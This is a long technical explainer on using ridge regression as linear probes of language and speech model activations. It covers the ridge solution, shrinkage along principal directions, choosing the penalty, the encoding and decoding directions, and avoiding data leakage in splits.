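# Ridge regression as a probe of neural network activations: choosing the penalty and measuring explained variance

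## Ridge regression as a probe, in two directions

Ridge regression is linear regression with a penalty on large weights. Statisticians devised it for data whose inputs are so strongly correlated that ordinary regression gives unstable weights. Neural network researchers now use it as a probe, a simple model that relates a network's activations to a property people can name, such as the latitude of a city or the identity of a speaker. They fit the probe after the network has been trained, without changing the network.

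### Hidden states, probes and data

A transformer, the type of network behind most language and speech models, takes in text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and audio as short frames. At each layer it computes a vector of d numbers, called the hidden state or activation, for every token or frame. In the Llama-2 language models, d ranges from 4,096 (7 billion parameters) to 8,192 (70 billion parameters). In the speech model wav2vec2, d is 768.

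Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, ran the names of 39,585 places through Llama-2 and stored the hidden state at the last token of each name. These vectors form the rows of a matrix H with n rows and d columns, here 39,585 by 4,096 for one layer of the smallest model. A second matrix, F, holds the features, with one row per sample and one column per measured quantity, here latitude and longitude. A categorical property such as speaker identity needs several columns, for instance one column of zeros and ones for each speaker. The columns for one property form a feature block.

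A probe with thousands of adjustable weights can fit its training data without learning anything that holds for new data. Researchers therefore fit the weights on training data, compare candidate penalties on validation data, and score the finished probe on test data used in neither step. *Feature-space selection with banded ridge regression* (Dupré la Tour, Eickenberg and colleagues, 2022) describes the usual routine, which is to average each penalty's validation score over several training and validation splits, pick the best penalty, and refit on all the data outside the test set.

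The score is usually held-out R², which is 1 minus the ratio of squared error to total variation on unseen samples. It is 1 for perfect predictions and negative when the predictions are worse than predicting the mean. Unexplained variance (UV) is 1 − R².

### The ridge objective and its solution

Let X hold the inputs and Y the outputs, each with one row per sample. Ridge regression picks the weight matrix W that minimises

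||Y − XW||² + λ||W||²

where the double bars with the exponent stand for the sum of the squares of all entries. The first term is the prediction error, the second the penalty, and λ sets the exchange rate between them. With λ = 0 the method is ordinary least squares (OLS). Setting the derivative with respect to W to zero gives (XᵀX + λI)W = XᵀY, where I is the identity matrix, and so

W = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹XᵀY.

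The matrix XᵀX has each input's sum of squares on its diagonal and the dot products between different inputs off the diagonal. Ridge adds λ only to the diagonal. Because the error is a sum over samples, doubling the data halves the relative weight of a given λ, so the penalty per sample, λ/n, is the figure to compare between data sets.

Both terms of the objective are sums over the outputs (the columns of Y), and each column of W affects only the terms for its own output. Fitting latitude and longitude together therefore gives the same weights as fitting them separately with the same penalty. Each output can also have its own penalty, though outputs often share one for convenience.

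The outputs do share the slowest step, which is factorising X. Any X can be written as USVᵀ, its singular value decomposition, where U and V have perpendicular columns of unit length and S is diagonal with entries s₁, s₂ and so on. The solution is then W = V·diag(sᵢ/(sᵢ² + λ))·UᵀY. A new penalty changes only the fractions, and a new output only adds a column to UᵀY, so one factorisation is enough for any number of outputs and candidate penalties. *Prevalidated ridge regression is a highly-efficient drop-in replacement for logistic regression* (2024) uses this shortcut for classification. It matters most when there are thousands of outputs. Dupré la Tour and colleagues model about 100,000 voxels (small volumes of brain tissue) at a time, and they point out that the lasso, which penalises absolute weights instead of squared ones, offers no such shortcut. Hastie's *Ridge Regularization* (2020)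 shows that when the inputs outnumber the n samples, the n by n matrix XXᵀ can replace the larger XᵀX, since the solution also equals Xᵀ(XXᵀ + λI)⁻¹Y.

Most probes also include an intercept, a constant added to every prediction. The penalty excludes it, because otherwise a probe for birth years would pull its predictions towards the year 0, and the result would depend on the calendar. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, state that the best intercept is therefore always the mean output minus the prediction at the mean input, so subtracting the column means from X and Y before the fit gives the same W and removes the need for an intercept. The formulas here assume that X and Y have been centred in this way.

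### Why ordinary least squares fails

When two inputs are nearly identical, a small change in the output can cause a large change in the OLS weights. Suppose that, over three samples, the first input takes the values (1, 0, −1) and the second takes the values (1.01, −0.02, −0.99). If the output is (2, 0, −2), OLS returns the weights 2 and 0. If the output is (2.1, −0.2, −1.9), it returns −8 and 10. Both fits are exact, but changing the output values by at most 0.2 has changed each weight by 10 and reversed the sign of the first. Ridge with λ = 1 returns 0.800 and 0.800 in the first case, and 0.798 and 0.803 in the second. However, its predictions are too small, because its weights sum to about 1.6 instead of 2.

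Hoerl and Kennard (1970) quantified this instability in *Ridge Regression*. When the linear model is true and the noise has variance σ², the squared distance between the OLS weights and the true ones averages σ² times the sum of 1/eigenvalue over the eigenvalues of XᵀX, which measure how much the inputs vary along each of their independent directions. In the example the smaller eigenvalue is about 0.0003, so the average squared distance is over 3,000 times the noise variance. Ridge adds λ to every eigenvalue before the inversion, and Hoerl and Kennard proved that some positive penalty always brings the weights closer to the true ones on average than OLS does. The range of penalties covered by their proof depends on the noise and on the unknown true weights, so the proof doesn't tell us which penalty to use.

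If two inputs are exact copies, OLS no longer has a unique solution. When both are (1, 0, −1), the weights 2 and 0 fit as well as 1 and 1, or 102 and −100, and XᵀX has no inverse. The same happens whenever the inputs outnumber the samples. Fitting 4,096 hidden dimensions to 3,000 names gives infinitely many OLS solutions with zero training error, even if the labels are shuffled. Emneby and colleagues used 8,000 prompts for a model with 4,096 dimensions so that their OLS solution would be unique, but a unique solution can still be unstable, as the near-copies above show.

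Ridge has a single solution in all these cases. As the textbook *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) explains, no eigenvalue of XᵀX + λI can be smaller than λ, so the inverse exists for any positive λ. As λ shrinks to zero, the ridge weights approach the OLS solution with the smallest sum of squared weights.

Hastie notes that ridge also gives identical inputs identical weights, and adds that these sum to the weight a single copy would get. The claim about the sum is only approximately true, and only for small penalties. With λ = 1, two exact copies in the example get 0.8 each, for a total of 1.6, while a single copy gets 4/3. Splitting a weight equally between two columns halves its sum of squares, so ridge penalizes a property less when several columns repeat it.

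### Decoding and encoding

The objective is the same whatever X and Y contain. A decoding probe uses the hidden states as X to predict a property, while an encoding probe uses the features as X to predict the hidden states.

| | Decoding probe | Encoding probe |
|---|---|---|
| Input X | hidden states H, n by d | features F, n by p |
| Output Y | one or more columns of F | hidden states H |
| Matrix to invert | HᵀH + λI, d by d | FᵀF + λI, p by p |
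| Question | Is the property available in the hidden states? | How much of the hidden states' variation do the features account for? |

A feature can be perfectly decodable from a network's activations and still explain almost none of their variance. Suppose a network has two hidden dimensions. The first holds 0.1 times a feature f that is either 1 or −1, the second holds an unrelated quantity that is either 10 or −10, and four samples cover the four combinations of these values. A decoding probe without a penalty puts a weight of 10 on the first dimension, recovers f perfectly, and scores R² = 1 on any new samples of the same kind. An encoding probe that predicts both dimensions from f can account for only 0.04 of the total sum of squares of 400.04, an R² of 0.0001.

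The penalty also affects the two directions differently. Setting λ = 0.04 reduces the decoding weight from 10 to 0.4/(0.04 + 0.04) = 5 and R² from 1 to 0.75, but it reduces the encoding weight only from 0.1 to 0.4/(4 + 0.04) ≈ 0.099. The decoding weight shrinks more because its input, the hidden dimension that carries f, varies much less than f itself, which is the input in encoding.

This matters more with real hidden states, which have thousands of dimensions, many of them correlated or nearly constant. Samples are seldom plentiful relative to the number of dimensions. Gurnee and Tegmark had 19,838 names of places in New York City for the 8,192 dimensions of the largest Llama-2, or about 2.4 names per weight before they set any aside for testing. They acknowledge that probes of this size can memorise substantially. In decoding, then, the choice of λ largely determines which directions of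 the hidden state the probe relies on.

In encoding, the large matrix is the output, so its size adds regressions without making any of them harder. How much the penalty matters depends on the features. A few distinct features measured on many samples give nearly the same fit for any small λ. *Beyond Decodability* (Shen, Bentum and colleagues, 2026) used roughly 230,000 audio frames but still needed a penalty, because its inputs included a zero-or-one column for each speaker. These columns sum to one in every row, so after centring each column equals minus the sum of the others, and OLS has no unique solution however large n is. Features that overlap less perfectly, such as a word's identity and its part of speech, create near-copies like those in the earlier example. In brain research, where analysts describe films and stories with very many correlated features and scanning time is short,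 encoding can need as heavy a penalty as decoding.

Shen and colleagues give a practical reason for wanting the second direction. From wav2vec2 they could decode speaker identity with 94.5% balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies for each class) and speech sounds with 70.3%. The two tasks differ in difficulty and number of classes, so the higher accuracy doesn't show that speaker identity matters more in this network. An encoding probe measures both properties on the same scale, by how much of the variation in the hidden states they explain. A researcher can remove one block of features, fit again and see how far R² falls. The result covers only the features on the list and depends on how the researcher represents them.

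### Lineage

Hoerl and Kennard wrote for people who used regression to run physical and chemical processes. They complained that least-squares weights often made no sense to anyone who knew the process. Engineers then had to treat the equation as a black box or drop inputs until the correlations between them went away. Arthur Hoerl had suggested ridge regression as a remedy in 1962. The name comes from the method's mathematical resemblance to the way he portrayed quadratic response functions. Numerical analysts know it as Tikhonov regularization (*Mathematics of Data Science*, 2026).

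The two directions come from neuroscience, where an encoding model predicts brain activity from a description of what a person sees or hears, and a decoding model predicts the stimulus from the activity. *Deep Neural Networks and Brain Alignment*, a survey by Oota, Chen and colleagues (2023), reports that ridge regression is common for both, and lists work by Mitchell and colleagues (2008) and Huth and colleagues (2016) among the encoding studies. The same setup applies almost unchanged to artificial networks, with a hidden dimension in place of a voxel.

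For some years, only the decoding direction carried over. In language research, "probe" came to mean a model, typically a classifier, that predicts a linguistic property from hidden states. In *Probing artificial neural networks*, Ivanova, Hewitt and Zaslavsky (2021) drew on neuroscience to argue that researchers should choose a probe's direction, like its expressivity, to suit an explicit goal. Gurnee and Tegmark then brought wide attention to ridge decoding probes with continuous targets. Their probe of the largest Llama-2 predicted latitude and longitude with a held-out R² of 0.911 for places around the world and 0.359 for places in New York City. Shen and colleagues worked in the opposite direction, reconstructing the hidden states of wav2vec2 and the text model BERT from features of sound, speaker, syntax and vocabulary.

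### Why the map stays linear

A flexible enough probe can compute the property itself, even if its inputs don't represent it explicitly. Dupré la Tour and colleagues give the example of an image. Its pixels determine what it depicts, so a powerful nonlinear model could predict the activity of a brain area that responds to objects from pixels alone, though the pixels do not explicitly represent objects. A linear map can only compute weighted sums of its inputs. It also works with small samples, lets analysts divide the explained variance among features, and in decoding yields a single direction per target, which a later experiment can use to push the hidden state.

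Restricting the probe to linear functions may reduce accuracy only slightly. Gurnee and Tegmark compared their ridge probes with small neural networks of 256 neurons. For the largest Llama-2, switching from ridge to the neural network raised R² from 0.911 to 0.926 on world places but lowered it from 0.359 to 0.312 on New York City.

Linearity is a weaker safeguard than it looks, however. *Beyond linear regression* (2022), written for cognitive neuroscience, argues that few research goals strictly require a linear map, and that linearity often stands in for low complexity, which researchers would do better to measure directly. A linear probe with 8,192 weights per target is not simple, and the penalty is what constrains it. Even with the penalty, the probe may supply structure that the network lacks. Gurnee and Tegmark give the example of a network that holds only a separate yes-or-no signal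 for each country. A linear probe could weight each signal by its country's latitude and so put every city at the centre of its country. When they withheld whole countries from training, the errors grew but stayed well below those expected by chance, which they count as weak evidence that the network holds more than country labels.

### Association, in either direction

Both probes measure how two sets of numbers vary together, and the property may be decodable for reasons that have little to do with the network's computation. Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, repeated the place probes on static word vectors, which give each word one fixed list of numbers based on the words that appear near it in text. The probes reached R² between 0.50 and 0.59 for coordinates, with no network processing the names. Probes on Llama-2 do much better, but a good part of any such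 score can be obtained from word associations. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, therefore proposes comparing every decoding score with a floor, the R² that simple inputs achieve without the hidden states.

A high score also does not establish that the network uses what the probe finds. Emneby and colleagues fitted an OLS probe for the birth years of named people in Llama-2-7B. On the data used to fit both probes, it had a lower prediction error than their ridge probe. They then transplanted the component of the hidden state along a probe's direction from one person to another, to see whether the model's answer would move towards the first person's decade. With the OLS direction, the error was the same as with no transplant, while a suitably penalised ridge direction reduced it by about half. Encoding has the same limit. Shen and colleagues call their probe observational, because a feature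 can account for much of the variation in a layer even if later layers ignore that variation. Only an intervention that changes the hidden state and records the effect on the output can show that the network depends on the feature.

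## What the penalty does to the fitted weights

The OLS and ridge probes for birth years were fitted to the same hidden states and labels, and differed only in λ. The penalty adds the same number to every diagonal entry of XᵀX, but it almost removes some parts of the OLS solution and leaves others nearly unchanged.

### One principal direction at a time

The principal directions of the inputs are perpendicular axes along which the samples' coordinates are uncorrelated. They are the columns of V in the singular value decomposition, and the variance along the i-th direction is sᵢ²/n. Rotating the inputs and weights onto these axes changes neither the predictions nor the sum of squared weights, so ridge regression gives the same probe in the new coordinates.

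In these coordinates the problem splits into small ones. Let z be a sample's coordinate along one direction, y its centred target value and w the weight on that direction. Because the coordinates are uncorrelated, no term of the squared error involves two different weights, and each weight minimises a sum of its own:

Σ(wz − y)² + λw²

Setting the derivative to zero gives w = Σzy/(Σz² + λ). Dividing the numerator and the denominator by n turns the sums into a covariance and a variance:

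w = covariance with the target / (variance + λ/n)

Emneby and colleagues build their account of ridge probes on this formula. With λ = 0 it gives the OLS weight, covariance over variance. Ridge therefore multiplies each OLS weight by a shrinkage factor of variance/(variance + λ/n). The factor is one half where the variance equals λ/n, close to 1 where the variance is much larger and close to 0 where it is much smaller. For three directions with variances 100, 1 and 0.01, the factors are:

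| Variance along the direction | λ/n = 0.1 | λ/n = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.999 | 0.990 |
| 1 | 0.909 | 0.500 |
| 0.01 | 0.091 | 0.010 |
| Sum (effective degrees of freedom) | 2.0 | 1.5 |

Raising the penalty tenfold shrinks the weight on the first direction by less than 1%, on the second by almost half and on the third by about nine tenths. The predictions shrink in the same way. *A high-bias, low-variance introduction to Machine Learning for physicists* (2018) explains that ordinary least squares and ridge both project the target onto the inputs' directions, and ridge then scales down each component by the factor for that direction.

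The sum of the factors is the effective degrees of freedom. OLS on three directions has three, and the penalties in the table reduce that to about 2.0 and 1.5. *Implicit Regularization Paths of Weighted Neural Representations* (2024) gives the general form as the trace of the matrix that turns training targets into fitted values, and notes that it cannot exceed the smaller of the number of inputs and the number of samples. *Linear Model and Extensions* defines the quantity as the covariance between each target value and its fitted value, summed over the samples and divided by the noise variance, so it measures how closely the fit follows the noise in the training data.

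Effective degrees of freedom can be defined in other ways. *A semi-automatic method to guide the choice of ridge parameter* (2012) favours the sum of the squared factors, which gives 1.23 instead of 1.5 for the second penalty in the table. For OLS, all the definitions give the number of inputs. Under any definition, the effective degrees of freedom are more informative than λ, because the same λ can leave a 4,096-dimensional probe with fifty of them or four thousand, depending on the scale of the hidden states. The convention for λ also varies. Kakade's lecture notes, *Ridge Regression; Dimensionality Reduction; and Feature Selection*, average the squared error over samples instead of summing it, so their λ corresponds to λ/n here.

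### Why low-variance directions get large OLS weights

Suppose that a direction has nothing to do with the target. Its true covariance with the target is zero, but in a sample of n it will not come out at exactly zero. The sample covariance is an average of n products that are as likely to be positive as negative, and its typical size is σ_direction·σ_target/√n, where the two σ are standard deviations. OLS divides this by the variance, σ_direction², and so the direction gets a typical weight of

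σ_target / (σ_direction·√n)

which grows without limit as the direction's variance goes to zero.

If the three directions in the table are all unrelated to a target with standard deviation 1, their typical OLS weights with 10,000 samples are 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1. The direction with the least variance therefore has 99% of the squared weight, although it is no more relevant than the others. Ridge with λ/n = 0.1 changes the typical weights to 0.0010, 0.0091 and 0.0091. Ridge also limits a direction's typical noise weight to σ_target/(2√λ), or 0.016 in this example, which it reaches when the direction's variance equals λ/n. Below that variance the weight falls towards zero, because the chance covariance keeps shrinking while the denominator of the ridge weight cannot fall below λ/n.

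Predictions are affected less than the weights. On new samples of the same kind, a large weight multiplies a small coordinate, so σ_direction cancels. Each unrelated direction then adds about σ_target²/n to the variance of the OLS predictions, regardless of its own variance, so the total harm to the predictions depends on how many such directions there are. The error in the weight vector is concentrated in the unrelated directions with the least variance. An OLS probe can therefore predict fairly well and still point mostly along directions unrelated to the target, which makes it a poor guide for interventions.

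In Llama-2-7B, most principal directions look unrelated to any one property. Emneby and colleagues used half of their prompts to find the principal directions and the other half to measure each direction's covariance with birth year. For 3,976 of the 4,096 directions, the covariance was within three standard errors of zero. About 11 directions would fall outside that range by chance, so most of the remaining 120 probably do covary with birth year. Some of the 3,976 may too, but too weakly to detect in a sample of this size.

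The OLS probe's errors are consistent with it having fitted noise in the training data. When Emneby and colleagues trained it on 80% of the 8,000 prompts, its mean squared error was 0.05 on the training prompts and 0.38 on the rest. OLS with d inputs and n training prompts fits a share d/n of the noise, so its training error is about the noise variance times 1 − d/n. For normally distributed inputs, its held-out error is about the noise variance divided by 1 − d/n. Here d/n is 4,096/6,400 = 0.64, so the held-out error should be about 1/0.36², or 7.7, times the training error, which is close to the reported ratio of 7.6. A ridge probe with a heavy penalty had an error of 0.27 on the training prompts and 0.28 on the held-out prompts.

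### The two limits of λ

As λ goes to zero, the weight on each direction with variance in the sample approaches its OLS value. A direction without variance has no covariance with the target either, so the formula gives it a weight of 0/(0 + λ/n), which is zero for every positive λ. There are many such directions when inputs outnumber samples, and any weight on them would lengthen the weight vector without changing the fit to the training data. The limit is therefore the shortest OLS solution, also called the minimum-norm solution. Software that computes OLS with a pseudoinverse returns this solution, and gradient descent on the squared error reaches it when the weights start at zero.

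As λ grows very large, the variance in the denominator becomes negligible, and w approaches the covariance times n/λ. All the weights shrink to zero, but their ratios approach those of the covariances. Suppose the target is the sum of the second and third coordinates in the table. Its covariances with the three directions are 0, 1 and 0.01. OLS gives the weights 0, 1 and 1. At λ/n = 1 they are 0, 0.5 and 0.0099, and in the limit the second is 100 times the third. The first direction has the most variance but gets no weight at any penalty, so a large λ does not simply turn the probe towards the direction of greatest variance. Emneby and colleagues report that their ridge probe on Llama-2-7B at λ = 10,000 put little weight on the direction with the most variance. The variance was 25,570 along that direction and 3.83 along the probe's own.

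This example assumes a covariance of exactly zero, but a sample covariance usually differs from zero by chance. With 8,000 prompts and a target of variance 1, a direction with variance 25,570 has a typical chance covariance of √25,570/√8,000 ≈ 1.8. A direction with variance 3.83 could have a covariance of at most √3.83 ≈ 2.0, even if it were perfectly correlated with the target. At λ = 10,000 (1.25 per sample), the formula divides the chance covariance by more than 25,000 and the other covariance by about 5, so chance has little effect on the weights. When the per-sample penalty is much larger than both variances, the formula divides both covariances by nearly the same number, and the weight due to chance can be about as large as the weight due to signal.

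### Bias against variance

Ridge predictions have two kinds of error. Bias is the error that would remain after averaging the fits over many repetitions with fresh noise, and it arises because the shrunken weights are systematically too small. The rest is the scatter of the individual fits around that average, which statisticians call the variance of the estimator. Let θ be the true weight on a direction, k its shrinkage factor and σ² the noise variance, meaning the variance of whatever part of the target the inputs cannot predict linearly. The direction then adds

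variance·θ²·(1 − k)² + (σ²/n)·k²

to the expected squared error of a prediction. The first term is the squared bias and the second the scatter. Timmermans and Alvarez (2026), in *Optimal ridge regularization revisited*, derive the sum of these terms over all directions for new noise on the same inputs. For one direction alone, the sum is smallest at λ = σ²/θ², whatever the direction's variance and however many samples there are.

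Suppose θ = 1 for all three directions in the table, with σ² = 10 and n = 100. The best λ is then 10 for each direction, or λ/n = 0.1.

| λ/n | Squared bias | Scatter | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (OLS) | 0 | 0.300 | 0.300 |
| 0.01 | 0.003 | 0.223 | 0.226 |
| 0.1 | 0.017 | 0.183 | 0.200 |
| 1 | 0.270 | 0.123 | 0.393 |

In this example, the best penalty reduces the OLS error by a third. A penalty ten times smaller still reduces it by a quarter, but one ten times larger gives a larger error than OLS. At the best penalty, the total error equals σ²/n times the effective degrees of freedom, which is 0.1 × 2.0, compared with 0.1 × 3 for OLS.

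True weights are rarely equal, but the same λ applies to every direction. Timmermans and Alvarez show that the best λ is still σ² divided by a weighted average of the θ². A direction's influence on this average is s⁴/(s² + λ)³, which is largest where the variance is twice λ/n. Directions with much more variance keep nearly all of their weight under any reasonable penalty, and those with much less hardly affect the predictions, so neither group has much effect on the best λ. Since λ also appears inside the average, Timmermans and Alvarez start with a guess, compute a new λ and repeat. They prove that this procedure converges when the noise is small enough. The equation sometimes has more than one solution, but in their simulations converging to the wrong one raised the error by at most one part in 10,000. Both σ² and the θ are unknown in practice, so researchers either estimate them or choose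 λ on validation data.

The ratio σ²/θ² also has a Bayesian interpretation. Suppose each weight has an independent normal prior with mean zero and variance τ². The posterior mean of the weights is then exactly the ridge solution with λ = σ²/τ². Breheny states this theorem in lecture slides on ridge regression. The best penalty is the noise variance divided by the prior variance of the weights, so a narrower prior means a larger penalty. Hastie contrasts this prior with the lasso's, which has wider tails and suits targets that depend on only a few inputs.

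The ridge prior gives a probe's weights the same spread in every direction, so a direction's expected share of the target's variance is proportional to its own variance. Choosing ridge therefore in effect assumes that the network carries the property mainly in directions along which its hidden states vary a lot. This assumption fails for the earlier two-dimensional network, because its feature sits in the dimension that varies far less. That example has no noise, so the best penalty is zero.

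### Keeping components and limiting rank

Principal component regression keeps the few directions with the most variance and fits OLS on those. *Linear Model and Extensions* compares it with ridge through its factors, which are 1 for the directions it keeps and 0 for the others. Keeping two of the three directions in the example gives factors of 1, 1 and 0, while ridge at λ/n = 0.1 gives 0.999, 0.909 and 0.091. Both have about two degrees of freedom and similar errors, 0.210 for principal component regression and 0.200 for ridge. The difference matters more when a property depends on a direction just below the cutoff. Principal component regression drops that direction entirely, while ridge keeps part of it, and that part grows smoothly as λ falls. In both methods, the target affects the factors only through the choice of the cutoff or of λ.

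Reduced-rank regression requires the weight matrix W to have a low rank, so that the predictions for all outputs are combinations of a few shared ones. In an encoding probe with hundreds of hidden dimensions as outputs, this can pool information between them, which ridge with a common penalty never does. In a decoding probe with one target, W is a single column and its rank is at most 1 anyway, so the restriction has no effect. A softer version penalises the nuclear norm, the sum of W's singular values. Ridge can be an alternative to these methods even when the weights have low-rank structure. Bing, Ning and Xu (2020), in *Adaptive Estimation in Multivariate Response Regression with Hidden Variables*, model the weights as the sum of a sparse part and a part that comes from a few unobserved variables, and use a ridge penalty for the second part.

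### When the best penalty is zero or negative

Hoerl and Kennard's proof that some positive penalty improves on OLS requires XᵀX to be invertible, and so more samples than inputs. Kobak, Lomond and Sanchez (2020) show in *The Optimal Ridge Penalty for Real-world High-dimensional Data* that the rule can fail without that condition. They predicted ten clinical measurements from the activity of 3,116 genes in the livers of 64 rats. With 50 randomly chosen genes, the error on held-out rats had a clear minimum at a positive λ. With all 3,116 genes, the smallest λ they tried was the best for five of the ten measurements and nearly as good as the best for four others.

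A large number of low-variance inputs already acts as a penalty. In the form Xᵀ(XXᵀ + λI)⁻¹Y of the ridge solution, XXᵀ holds the dot products between samples. Suppose we add q columns of random numbers to X, each with variance c/q. Every diagonal entry of XXᵀ then grows by a sum of q squares, which is close to c. The other entries change by sums of products of unrelated numbers, which are close to zero. The extra columns therefore have nearly the same effect as a penalty of c, which adds c to the diagonal. Kobak and colleagues prove that, as q grows, the minimum-norm solution's weights on the original inputs converge to the ridge weights for λ = c. The random columns fit part of the training targets, but their contributions on new samples average out to almost nothing.

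Low-variance directions in the hidden states could themselves act as a ridge penalty. If 4,000 of a layer's directions have a variance of 0.01 each and a probe has 100 samples, those directions act roughly like a λ of 40, or 0.4 per sample, before the researcher adds any penalty. The best explicit penalty is the penalty the problem calls for minus this amount, as *On the effect of noise on fitting linear regression models* (2024) derives for added noise columns. The result can be zero or negative, and a negative λ undoes some of the excess shrinkage by making the shrinkage factors larger than 1.

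Kobak and colleagues measured the effect in simulations with 64 samples, in which all the inputs were weakly correlated and contributed equally to the target. The best λ was 31 with 50 inputs, negative from about 600 inputs, and −150 with 1,000. It was also negative for images of handwritten digits, at about −80 with 64 training images and 2,000 random nonlinear features. That figure excludes the 20 of their 100 training sets whose smallest squared singular value was below 100. As λ approaches minus the smallest squared singular value, the denominator in one direction's weight approaches zero and the error becomes very large, so negative penalties are hard to use safely.

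Whether the best penalty is positive depends on how the true weights align with the principal directions. *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation* (Hastie, Montanari and colleagues, 2019) analyzes the limit where the numbers of inputs and samples grow in a fixed ratio. Some positive λ always outperforms the minimum-norm solution if the true weights point in a random direction relative to the principal directions, or if all directions have equal variance. But if the inputs are many noisy measurements of a few underlying variables and the target depends on those variables, the true weights lie along the directions with the most variance, and with enough inputs the best λ goes to zero. *Optimal Ridge Regularization for Out-of-Distribution Prediction* (2024) reports that such cases occur at high dimension and moderate signal-to-noise ratio.

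Having more inputs than samples is not enough to bring the best penalty near zero. Without a penalty, the held-out error rises steeply as the number of inputs approaches the number of samples, because some direction then has almost no variance in the sample though it varies normally in new data. Past that point the error falls again because, as Hastie and colleagues explain, extra inputs let the minimum-norm solution fit the same targets with smaller weights. *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression* (2019) makes the requirement precise: the low-variance directions must be numerous compared with the number of samples, with directions that have less variance than the rest counting for less. A probe with 3,000 names and 4,096 hidden dimensions is still close to the peak in error and is likely to need a positive penalty. The best penalty is more likely to be near zero for a probe with a hundred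 names, provided that the property lies in the high-variance directions.

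## Preparing the data and choosing the penalty by prediction

Nobody knows the noise or the true weights for a real network, so researchers usually choose the penalty by how well the probe predicts held-out samples. Most mistakes happen earlier, when they collect, scale and split the data.

### Layer, token position and sample

A researcher first chooses the layer and tokens whose hidden states become the rows of H. Gurnee and Tegmark use the last token of each place name, which suits a model that processes text from left to right because it is the only token in the name whose state can depend on the whole name. For sentences, researchers can also average the states of all tokens or take the maximum of each dimension across tokens. Hazenoot, Ren and Zohrehvand (2026) compared these options in *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations*, using 2,000 sentences for each of the environmental,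 social and governance topics, mostly from company reports. The last token gave the best environmental probe, and the maximum gave the best social and governance probes.

The way token states are combined can also add information to the rows. In *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?*, Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues (2024) predicted people's brain activity from the hidden states of the language model GPT2-XL, summed over all the tokens in a sentence. Even with random, untrained weights, GPT2-XL adds a positive average component to each token's state, so the sum grows with the number of tokens and reveals the sentence's length. In two reading experiments, sentence length and position accounted for at least 98% of the variance in brain activity that the untrained network explained.

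Choosing a layer also requires validation data. In *RAPTOR*, Gao, Zhu and colleagues (2026) fit a separate probe at each layer and pick the layer with the highest validation accuracy. Feghhi and colleagues instead picked the GPT2-XL layer with the best score on the test data, which makes that score somewhat too high.

### Centring and scaling

After centring, the researcher decides whether to scale the inputs. OLS gives the same predictions in any units, but ridge regression does not. Standardising divides each column j by its standard deviation sⱼ. If wⱼ is the weight on the original column, the weight on the new one is sⱼwⱼ, and the penalty becomes

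λ·Σ(sⱼwⱼ)² = Σ(λsⱼ²)·wⱼ²

Standardising is therefore equivalent to leaving the columns alone and penalising each weight by λ times its column's variance. A column with standard deviation 10 gets a penalty 10,000 times as heavy as one with standard deviation 0.1. (The same equivalence allows a separate penalty for each feature block, which a later section covers.)

In the earlier network with two hidden dimensions, a penalty of 0.04 reduced the decoding R² from 1 to 0.75 because the dimension that carries the feature has low variance. Standardising gives that dimension a variance of 1. The same penalty then leaves a weight of 4/4.04 ≈ 0.99, and R² is 0.9999. But standardising would have amplified the dimension just as much if it had held only noise. Gao and colleagues standardise so that a few high-variance dimensions do not dominate the choice of λ. This is a sensible default for hidden states,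 though it can hurt when many low-variance dimensions are irrelevant to the target.

Standardised columns can still be correlated, in which case their principal directions have unequal variances. Whitening, which rescales those directions to unit variance, would give them all the same shrinkage factor, 1/(1 + λ/n). The probe would then point in the OLS direction at every penalty, and λ would change only its length.

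In an encoding probe the inputs are features, often in different units, so some scaling is hard to avoid. But standardising removes the extra shrinkage that ridge otherwise applies to rare binary features. Suppose a column of zeros and ones marks a speaker who appears in 1% of 10,000 audio frames. After centring, the column's sum of squares is 99. With λ = 100, and ignoring the other columns, ridge shrinks the weight to 99/199 of its OLS value, or about half. After standardising, the sum of squares is 10,000 and the weight is 99% of its OLS value. The extra shrinkage makes sense for rare speakers because their estimates are based on the fewest frames.

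The means and standard deviations used for scaling should come from the training rows alone. Hazenoot and colleagues recompute them in every cross-validation fold and describe the leak this prevents as minor. It usually is with a few thousand rows, because scaling does not use the labels. Leaks from steps that use the labels can be serious. For example, picking the hundred dimensions most correlated with the target on all rows, before splitting, can produce a good validation score even when the data are pure noise.

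### Keeping related samples together

A random split gives a fair test only if the rows are independent. Tokens of one text are not, and neither are frames of one speaker. Suppose a researcher tries to decode age from 100 speakers with 50 frames each, and the hidden states identify the speaker but hold no general information about age. A random split puts frames of every speaker into both the training and the test data. With 768 dimensions, the probe can fit a separate age for each of the 100 speakers, so its test R² is close to 1. On new speakers it would be zero or negative. The remedy is to assign whole speakers, texts or recordings to one side of the split. (Holding out whole continents or periods is stricter still, and belongs with the measurement of explained variance.)

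Feghhi and colleagues show how much a random split can distort results. In their two main experiments, people read short passages totaling 384 sentences in one and 243 in the other, while a scanner took one image per sentence. Earlier studies had split these sentences at random, so the training data usually included other sentences from the same passage as a test sentence. Scans taken close together resemble each other for many reasons unrelated to language.

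To measure how much this resemblance alone can explain, they built a predictor with no linguistic content. It starts as an identity matrix, with one row and one column per sentence. A smoothing filter then spreads each 1 over the neighbouring sentences of the same passage. Nearby sentences in a passage therefore get similar rows, while sentences from different passages get rows that don't overlap.

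With random splits, this predictor achieved a higher R² than GPT2-XL in both experiments and accounted for 81.5% and 62.7% of the variance that GPT2-XL explained. Random splits also largely reversed the ranking of GPT2-XL's layers. The early and late layers scored best under random splits, while the middle layers scored best when the data were split by whole passages. The correlations between the layers' scores under the two kinds of split were −0.93 and −0.76. In another dataset, with a scan every two seconds during stories, the time-based predictor's R² under random splits was about 104 times GPT2-XL's. When the researchers held out whole stories, GPT2-XL did no better than predicting the mean.

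The time-based predictor cannot work on a new passage. The columns for that passage are zero throughout the training data, so ridge gives them no weight and predicts the same value for every sentence in the passage. Hidden states contain no scanner drift, but neighbouring tokens share most of their context, and neighbouring audio frames often belong to the same sound. It is therefore worth running the same control on hidden states, by fitting a probe to time and document identity alone and measuring how much of the score it reproduces.

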